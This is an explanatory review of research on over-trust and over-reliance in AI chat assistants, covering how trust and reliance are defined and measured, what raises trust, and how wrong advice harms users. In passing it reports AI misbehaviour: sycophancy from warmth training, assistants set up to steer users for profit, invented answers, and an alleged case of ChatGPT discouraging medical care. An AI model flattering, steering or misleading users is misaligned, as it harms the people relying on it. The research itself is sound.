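# Over-trust in AI assistants, the risks it creates, and whether education can reduce it

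## What trust, reliance and over-trust mean

Over-trust in an AI assistant is trust that exceeds what the assistant's competence or aims justify. AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. They run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on very large collections of it. People ask them about health, money, work and relationships. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used such tools for health information or advice in the past year. An assistant's answers read smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so a user who lacks the relevant knowledge often has little to judge them by except a general sense of how far to trust the assistant.

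Research on the problem began before chatbots, with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the work up to then. The review's opening cases include examples of both too much and too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

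### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as taking the assistant's advice, pasting in its code or letting it send an email.

They describe trust as an attitude within a longer sequence. Beliefs about a system shape that attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since people who think they can do the job themselves have less reason to hand it over.

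Some researchers define trust differently. In a much-cited 1995 paper, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a conference paper, compares the two definitions and proposes that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For example, a cook whose opinion of an assistant stays the same may follow its soup recipe but refuse its advice on which wild mushrooms are safe to add, because the risk is greater.

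Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students of computer science and found that their attitudes and behaviour did not always match. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Another trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge of the subject but avoided asking them for help so as not to bother them. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is, but the interviews show that reliance without trust and trust without reliance both occur. Trust without reliance also happens with chatbots. For example, a translator may trust one but never use it at work because a client's contract forbids it.

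### Trust in what?

Studies that report a change in "trust" may have measured quite different things. Some measure trust in AI in general. For example, the questionnaire in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) includes the statements "AI generally produces correct results" and "AI sometimes deceives people", which a respondent could answer with a chatbot or a self-driving car in mind. Because of this ambiguity, *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a separate six-item scale for language models and validated it on 1,000 US respondents.

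General trust is a poor measure of trust in a particular system. Lee and See found no reliable relationship between the two in the literature on trust between people. They also describe an automation experiment in which, in one condition, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation surprisingly caught more of the system's failures (53.4%) than people with a weak tendency (18.7%).

In other studies, people answer questions about one named assistant, and their trust in its competence can be separated from their trust in its intentions. The assistant may not have intentions in the human sense, but a developer or business sets it up for a purpose, which may not match the user's. A shop's assistant could describe every product accurately and still steer customers towards the ones with the highest profit margin. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants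 answered eleven questions about a named assistant, and their answers fell statistically into two groups: trust that the assistant works, and a "human-like" trust that covers both its honesty and its goodwill. The researchers had expected honesty and goodwill to form separate groups, but answers about them correlated at .97.

Trust with personal data is a separate kind of trust. It concerns where a conversation goes, who can read it and how long a company keeps it. A correct answer about blood pressure is not evidence about any of these. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would give an assistant their name, address and phone number, or the details of a health problem.

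A result about one kind of trust may not hold for the others. A lesson showing an assistant's arithmetic mistakes gives people a reason to doubt its competence but not its maker's motives, and it may not lead them to protect their privacy. However, in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with 500 US adults, information about the risks of chatbots lowered scores on every part of the trust questionnaire, including the parts on competence, honesty, goodwill and data sharing. A broad warning can evidently lower all of these at once, but researchers need to test whether a narrower one does in each study.

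### When trust is too high

Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability. Trust that matches capability falls on the diagonal, and they call it calibrated. Over-trust lies above the diagonal, and distrust, which later writers often call under-trust, lies below it. High trust in a reliable system is calibrated, so a survey showing that people trust chatbots a great deal is not evidence of over-trust unless someone has also measured how well the chatbots do what people use them for. Capability here has to include the system's aims, because a skilled assistant that someone has set up to mislead deserves little trust.

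People also need to calibrate their trust for each task, because a language model may do very well on one kind of question and badly on a similar one. Someone who trusts it moderately on every task could be right on average but still trust it too much or too little on nearly every one. Lee and See say trust has specificity when it follows the capabilities of particular functions and changes when those capabilities do. New versions make calibration harder, since a level of trust that was too high for last year's model may suit its successor.

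Yarza Navarro-Schär, writing for the MIT AgeLab, a research group on ageing, illustrates over-trust with a lawsuit against OpenAI. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly described his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. He entered intensive care in July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

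A bad outcome does not prove over-trust, though. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and a user can do that even when their trust is well founded. For example, a user may know that a system is right 99 times in 100 and accept the one answer that is wrong. A user can also over-trust without over-relying, if they have complete faith in a poor assistant but have so far asked it only easy questions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats over-reliance as a behaviour, not a feeling, but defines it slightly more widely to include handing over decisions that a person should have kept.

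### Counting the errors

Where a task has right answers, researchers can count both kinds of mistake. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. That gives four cases:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
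| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Each mistake has its own rate:

- over-reliance rate = accepted wrong outputs / all wrong outputs
- under-reliance rate = rejected right outputs / all right outputs

In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers she accepted, 12/20 or 60%, and her under-reliance rate is the share of right answers she rejected, 8/80 or 10%. She responded appropriately to 80 answers, accepting 72 right ones and rejecting 8 wrong ones. She would have matched that total by accepting every answer unread.

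Now a warning makes her more suspicious, and from the same 100 answers she accepts 60 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Over-reliance falls to 45%, and a study that measured only this would report a success. But under-reliance has risen to 25%, and her appropriate responses have dropped from 80 to 71. She accepts fewer answers of both kinds. Her discernment, the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, is unchanged if we score it as the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones (30 points both times). The warning could still be worthwhile. If accepting a wrong answer means a wrong dose of medicine and rejecting a right one means only a phone call to a pharmacist, three fewer errors may well justify twelve extra calls.

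The same thing happens in real data, in the opposite direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw what it had concluded from each source. The second group followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. People took agreement between the two conclusions as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. A combined score for appropriate reliance was higher in the second group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The score alone would not have shown that these people were no better at telling right advice from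 wrong.

Published rates of over-reliance are not always comparable, because their denominators differ. One formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the number of cases in which a user switched from a right answer to a wrong one by the number of cases in which the user and the AI disagreed at first. A user who was wrong from the start and accepted the same wrong answer from the AI counts as over-relying in the table above but not under this formula.

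### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and short ones can work. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores shifted when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which is not the same as actual reliance. The review adds that a high or low score alone does not show good judgement. Deciding whether a score of 4 out of 5 is too high requires knowing how trustworthy the system is.

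Experimenters mostly measure reliance with advice tasks, in which a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this task. The simplest measure is how often the final answer agrees with the AI's, but that also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this by counting how often people drop their own answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure, as a share of the distance between that figure and their first guess. Someone who guesses 200, sees 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of 0.5. None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does, by separating people who abandon a correct answer for wrong advice from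 people who keep a wrong answer despite correct advice.

Such tasks are poorly suited to studying chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may take one paragraph of a reply, doubt a figure in the next and then rephrase the question, so researchers have no single moment of acceptance to record. Advice about a career or a relationship often has no agreed right answer. They suggest measuring how much of a reply the user keeps in their final text, and following people for days or weeks to see whether they got what they wanted. The choice of participants is another concern, since in 20 of the 22 reviewed studies they were lay people or online crowd workers, often with little at stake in the task.

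A third approach is to measure whether people check what the AI tells them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to label users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Among replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, 28.7% asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The study counted the rest as acceptance, meaning only that the user carried on without visible objection. Chat logs don't show what people privately believe, what they look up elsewhere, or whether a check caught an error.

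The figure is higher when people are asked about their own checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 mostly young and technically minded chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Both figures could be right, because the survey asked about a habit and included checks outside the chat, but people may also overstate how much they check. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each and found no detectable link between them either (a correlation of .01). Such coarse measures cannot prove that the two are unrelated, but the result is a reason not to read frequent checking as a sign of distrust.

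These measures cover different stages of one causal chain. Features of the assistant and the user raise or lower trust. Trust, convenience, time and risk then affect how much people rely on the assistant. Reliance causes harm when the output is wrong or the assistant's aims conflict with the user's. Education acts near the start of the chain by changing what people know. It can lower trust, weaken persuasion or improve judgement, but it may achieve only one of these.

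## What raises trust in a chatbot, and how far trust governs what people do

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 49% said they used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, though the question's wording had changed in between. About a quarter used one every day.

Many Americans use chatbots without thinking well of AI. Four in ten adults in the same survey expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and about seven in ten expected it to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect harm, although chatbot use is most common among young people.

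### What surveys find about trust and checking

How many people say they trust AI depends heavily on the question. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the university ran with the accounting firm KPMG in late 2024 and early 2025. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts trust in news from chatbots at 20% worldwide, compared with 37% for news in general. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the AI summaries that appear above search results. Of those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

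Nearly all the people who use chatbots for health information told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they found it at least somewhat helpful, but they were split on whether they felt comfortable sharing their own health details.

People who use chatbots trust them more than people who don't. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted the news chatbots give, compared with 17% of non-users. A single survey cannot establish the reason. Trust may lead people to take up chatbots, good experiences may build trust, or people who find chatbots unreliable may stop using them. Users also don't think chatbots are always right. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

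Figures on checking vary even more than those on trust:

- In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, as GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported.
- In a 2025 poll by YouGov, 24% of people said they compare an AI search summary with the links below it, and 17% said they check the sources it used.
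- In a survey by F-Secure (2026), a company that sells security software, 29.9% said they regularly check chatbot answers and 35.5% said they rarely or never do. Yet about nine in ten accepted that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

All of these are people's own accounts of what they do, and browsing records are less flattering. Pew researchers collected such records from 900 US adults in March 2025. Library Learning Space, a news site for librarians, reports that these users very rarely clicked on the sources an AI summary cited.

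### Conversational delivery

The best direct evidence that style affects trust comes from *Chat but Verify*, an experiment by Liao and Sundar at Penn State University. They tested whether a chattier assistant makes people more willing to believe false information, and whether a chance to verify the information undoes the effect. They preregistered the design, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data.

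*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a prepared set and got an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated how credible they found the assistant.

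The researchers varied two things at random. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational, and the page offered one of four levels of verification:

- no verification option
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants had to click to check the information before going on
- the same kind of button, which they could click or ignore

People who got the more conversational version trusted it more, even though what it told them was false. Liao and Sundar explain this by a mental shortcut they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotion. A chatty assistant is less likely to bring this assumption to mind, so people are less wary. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored, because it is "hyper-specific to your particular question".

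The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that conversational style raises trust. The evidence on verification is a little weaker, because people who click an optional button may be more sceptical to begin with, though this problem doesn't affect the compulsory button. A larger limitation is that participants saw only false information, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a verification button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or makes them doubt both. It also measured beliefs after one exchange, and nobody had to act on the advice.

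An earlier experiment is consistent with this. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites work by Anderl and colleagues, who found that people judged information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting errors in the conversation.

### Human-likeness, warmth, confidence and agreement

A human name, a voice or an avatar encourages people to treat a program like a person and to assume that it means well. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) summarises research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that some participants interacted with AI as if it were a person, often unconsciously. Some asked it for advice on a break-up or used it for company while working from home.

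Yazan and colleagues review a study by Jung and colleagues, which found that people who saw ChatGPT as more human-like trusted it more, and one by Cao and colleagues, which found that people forgave a more human-like chatbot's errors more readily. The first finding is a correlation, so trusting a chatbot could just as easily lead people to see it as human-like.

Warmth means friendliness, praise and apparent concern. Psychologists have long argued that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence, and that warmth signals good intentions. If the same holds for chatbots, a friendly tone should mostly raise trust in an assistant's goodwill, but it could also raise trust in its answers. Takayanagi and colleagues, also in that review, found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. Xiao and colleagues found that warmth lowered people's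 sense of risk but did not make them more willing to accept a chatbot.

A confident tone raises trust because confidence is often a fair guide to knowledge among people. It is a much poorer guide with a language model, whose answers read smoothly whether or not they are correct. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with an AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants were less inclined to trust it and agreed with its answers less often. This reduction in trust is an improvement only if the system hedges more when it is wrong.

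An answer can also sound authoritative by mentioning research or experts. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of answers that users could have checked contained such language, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Correcting for errors in the software that counted these phrases lowers the 31.9% to about 21%.

When a chatbot agrees with users, it probably seems more sensible to them and gives them little reason to look further. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment in which an assistant that shared users' opinions gained more trust. *The Decision to Verify* cites Elsweiler and colleagues, who found that people fail to check search results that fit their beliefs.

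Experiments try to vary one cue at a time, but real products combine them, and the cues may also affect accuracy. *Personalized to Persuade* cites separate work by Ibrahim and co-authors in which training a language model to sound warmer made it less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. People would trust a chatbot trained that way more, even though its answers would be less reliable.

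### Who checks an answer, and who accepts a wrong one

The main experiment in *The Decision to Verify* examined what people do when checking is easy. It gave 199 adults six multiple-choice factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins.

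About half the participants saw a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to keep exploring the subject. Everyone could ask the chatbot more questions, click a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit; 82 people opened an ordinary website on all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open any outside source and more likely to send the chatbot another message, so some of them were asking it to confirm its own claims.

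The table gives the study's estimates, in log-odds, of how each factor was associated with a correct final answer. A positive number means a higher chance of answering correctly. The estimates in the first three rows are for a one-standard-deviation increase, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | +0.54 | −0.37 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
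| Belief that the question is hard for the chatbot | −1.55 | +0.91 | −0.17 |
| Self-rated familiarity with AI and chatbots | −0.15 (n.s.) | +0.41 | +0.14 (n.s.) |
| Warm rather than neutral style | +0.66 (n.s.) | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.18 (n.s.) |

When the chatbot was right, an increase of one standard deviation in trust raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.54, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. When the chatbot was wrong, the same increase lowered the odds by about 30%. Across all answers, the two effects cancelled out. People with higher trust accepted more of what the chatbot told them, whether it was right or wrong, and neither they nor people with lower trust were better at telling the difference.

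Familiarity with AI looks more promising. People who were more familiar with AI gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong, with no clear difference when it was right. They were no more likely to check, but they may have been better at weighing what they found. However, participants rated their own familiarity and the study included no teaching, so it can't show that a course would have the same effect.

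Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = .030), but did not change how often they checked. The paper suggests that warmth influenced people without their noticing, especially when their sources conflicted. Only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided, but this is weak evidence that the others were unaware of its influence.

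It is also unclear whether warmth has a special effect on wrong answers. Its estimated effect on agreement was 0.72 when the chatbot was wrong and 0.66 when it was right, though the second estimate just missed statistical significance. The simpler reading is that a friendly tone made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. People agreed with the warm chatbot's errors more often, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall detectably, since some of them would otherwise have picked a different wrong option.

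### Persuasion without a change in trust

In the *Personalized to Persuade* experiment, 407 UK adults read about Harborview, a fictional city considering an automatic flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting aside a large budget for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants voted for or against the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

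Participants then chatted with an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but in one of four styles. Its tone was either warm or neutral, and its explanations were either plain or related to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which the study calls contextualisation. Participants then voted and rated the experts again before answering questions about their trust in the assistant.

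The assistant had a large influence in every style. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it moved the other way. The experiment had no group that read the same arguments from a person or on a plain page, so the arguments themselves, rather than deference to AI, may explain much of this shift. Because the scenario had no right answer, the figures measure reliance but not over-reliance.

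Neither warmth nor contextualisation changed trust detectably or made the assistant more persuasive. An assistant with only one of these features shifted confidence by about seven points less than the plain, neutral assistant, while an assistant with both shifted it about as much as the plain one. The researchers suggest that praise or personal references may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they did not test this. The assistant's style made no detectable difference to votes.

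Competent trust, the belief that the assistant is capable, still predicted a larger shift away from the experts and a greater chance of rejecting the budget. The link was weak; people whose competent trust was one standard deviation higher were persuaded about a fifth of a standard deviation more.

Emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the assistant, predicted *less* persuasion, by almost exactly as much as trust in its capability predicted more. The two kinds of trust were closely correlated (about .77), so most people were high on both or low on both. For someone a standard deviation higher on both, the predicted increase in persuasion is practically zero. Predicted persuasion was higher for people who thought the assistant more capable than comforting, a pattern that a single trust score would have hidden.

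The researchers also tested whether trust mediated the effects, meaning whether warmth and contextualisation worked *through* trust. A mediation analysis multiplies two links:

indirect effect = (effect of the cue on trust) × (association between trust and the outcome)

Warmth had almost no effect on competent trust, so its indirect effect on persuasion through that trust was also close to zero, at −.005, compared with a direct effect of −.150. This is good evidence that warmth did not work through trust in this experiment. It is very little evidence of what a change in trust would have done, because warmth barely changed it.

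Participants also rated the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, as they did in the question-answering study. Today's chatbots may be friendly enough by default that a few emojis add little.

### What people do in real conversations

People in experiments spend a few minutes on unfamiliar questions, while Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations cover people's own work and worries.

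The rate at which users questioned or disputed answers averaged 28.7% but varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of those answers. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those seeking technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but 5.2% of those seeking help with writing. Faulty code is often easier to notice than a dull paragraph because it fails as soon as someone runs it.

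Questioning one answer seems to make a user only slightly more likely, if at all, to question the next. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, their estimates ranged from slightly below zero to about eight points, depending on the method.

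Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence when an answer expressed uncertainty, with the chance of a request relative to acceptance about 10% higher. The topic and stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though none of these predicted them well. The records don't show whether people who asked for evidence trusted the chatbot less or just had more at stake.

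### Why lowering trust might not change conduct

People who trust chatbots less check the answers more and agree with them less. The evidence so far does not establish that lowering someone's trust would make them behave the same way.

One reason is when trust was measured. *The Decision to Verify* describes trust as something that people brought with them, but its questionnaire came after the six questions. Someone who checked every answer would have found several errors and might well have reported low trust as a result. One participant wrote that chatbots "were mostly wrong", which seems to describe the answers in the task. Low trust may therefore have been as much a result of checking as a cause of it. The budget experiment also measured trust after the decision, and its researchers say this prevents them from treating trust as the mechanism. People who had just changed their vote may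 have rated the assistant as competent partly to make sense of the change.

Self-confidence also complicates the link between trust and behavior. In the question-answering study, people who felt surer of their final answer were less likely to have gone along with the chatbot's errors. A warning could make a patient as wary of a chatbot's advice on a dose as a nurse may be, but the patient still wouldn't know the right dose, as the nurse may. Feeling knowledgeable is not enough to resist the chatbot's errors, since participants who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with them more often.

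Whether people accept a chatbot's answer may depend more on their judgement of the task than on their general trust in chatbots. The strongest predictor of disagreement with the chatbot was the belief that a question was too hard for it, and this belief was associated with rejecting both right and wrong answers. A person can believe this about one question while trusting chatbots on most others, so lowering their general trust might not change that belief. Convincing them that every question is too hard for a chatbot would lead them to reject right answers.

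People also have to be able to check a chatbot's answers. Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, partly because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily confirm them. Most everyday searches may be less misleading, but Aslett and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found in experiments on false news that searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Participants who consulted other AI tools did answer more accurately, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways, because opening more AI pages than usual for a particular question made no difference to accuracy.

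Finally, people rely on chatbots for reasons that have little to do with trust. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of those who use chatbots for news said they do so because it is faster than other ways of getting it. Someone who learns to doubt the answers may keep using them unchecked because checking still takes as long as before.

A convincing test would randomly assign people to something that lowers their trust, measure that trust before they make any decisions, and then see whether they handle right and wrong answers differently. But a lesson that lowers trust may also teach people what to look for, and that knowledge could be what changes their behaviour. Separating the two effects takes further analysis, which researchers have attempted with a role-play tutorial on chatbot failures, discussed later.

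## How misplaced trust leads to harm

Trust in an assistant does no damage on its own. A person also has to rely on the assistant, and then something has to go wrong. The case that over-trust is dangerous rests on four routes from trust to harm:

| Route | What the user does | What turns it into harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers | Acts on an answer without testing it | The answer is wrong and the mistake matters |
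| Disclosing private information | Confides in the assistant | Somebody leaks, sells or exploits the details |
| Being steered | Takes the advice as meant for their own good | Somebody has set the assistant up to serve other aims |
| Handing over decisions or permissions | Lets the assistant choose or act | Nobody looks at the choice before it takes effect |

The evidence is strongest for wrong answers and steering, which researchers can reproduce fairly safely in an experiment.

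### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement with little scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool one task, such as long division, and keeps thinking about the rest.

Experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

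In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the others could open a chat with ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time. People with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

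The second figure has been widely repeated. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. But this covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot, and many of them would have reached the same wrong answer alone, since people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Overall accuracy is a better guide to what the chatbot changed. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone.

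People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, with about 3.5 times the odds for each additional standard deviation of trust. Here too, the trust questionnaire came after the task, so catching errors may have lowered people's trust.

In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not detectably change how well they told right advice from wrong. In a third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw, but they rejected 42.3%, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers. Their discernment, the gap between the acceptance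 rates for right and wrong answers, was 34.5 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the control group. Because they received both money and feedback, it isn't clear which helped.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know something can avoid a mistake by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI changes that decision. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them leave any question unanswered. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent them, and the one in these experiments nearly always did.

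The table shows how often people withheld an answer when they were not rewarded for accuracy. The group sizes also include people in the later experiments who were playing for money.

| Experiment | How the AI's advice arrived | Withheld an answer, no AI | Withheld an answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310) | Prerecorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
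| 2 (812) | Prerecorded, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 (843) | Prerecorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 (853) | Prerecorded, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

In the conditions that offered no rewards, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so guessing at questions they would otherwise have left blank can't fully explain the drop. Some must have given a wrong answer where they would have given a correct one without AI. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

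In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With the AI, they did somewhat better than participants not playing for money (14% to 17% correct, compared with 7% to 11%), and where asking was optional they asked for its advice less often. They still withheld only 2% to 8% of their answers, compared with 21% to 41% among people who had the same incentive but no AI.

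Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether trust is the reason. People may have believed the AI, or they may have found it easier to commit to an answer once one was on the screen. The AI's fluency may also have removed the doubt that would otherwise have stopped them. Copying an answer is also a quick way to finish a short online survey about film trivia. The choice of model matters too, because stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

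### Wrong answers in medicine

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a higher-stakes trial with 111 medical students in China. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main hospital placements. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, another read correct AI explanations, and a third read misleading ones the researchers had written to sound plausible.

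*AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students' diagnostic accuracy was 21% with no help, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence from 1.42 to roughly 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students given misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The option that the misleading explanation favoured made up 70% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% of wrong answers in the group without help.

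These students scored close to chance even without the AI, since exams of this kind usually offer about five options. It's also odd that correct explanations helped so little, because they should have raised scores a good deal if students simply deferred to the AI. Researchers should replicate this asymmetry before anyone bases policy on it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a larger experiment on skin conditions, with nearly 800 participants ranging from members of the public to family doctors. An AI tool suggested diagnoses and explained them in plain language. The explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and medical students fell in between. Doctors knew enough to test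 the explanations, whereas lay people could end up treating them as evidence for the diagnosis.

### From vulnerability to everyday harm

All of these researchers supplied wrong advice on purpose. Their results therefore measure how vulnerable people are when an assistant errs, and not how often an assistant harms anyone in daily life. For that one also needs to know how often it is wrong. If an assistant is right with probability *p*, then on average:

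change in accuracy = *p* × gain when it is right − (1 − *p*) × loss when it is wrong

The two sides balance when *p* = loss / (gain + loss). An assistant that is right more often than that leaves its users more accurate on average, even if they follow its errors. Applied to the three studies that tested both right and wrong advice, the formula gives very different thresholds:

| Study | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even reliability |
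|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 25 points | 14 points | 36% |
| Columbia DBMI, skin conditions, lay people | about 13% | about 21% | 62% |
| Teng and colleagues, exam questions | 2 points | 12 points | 86% |

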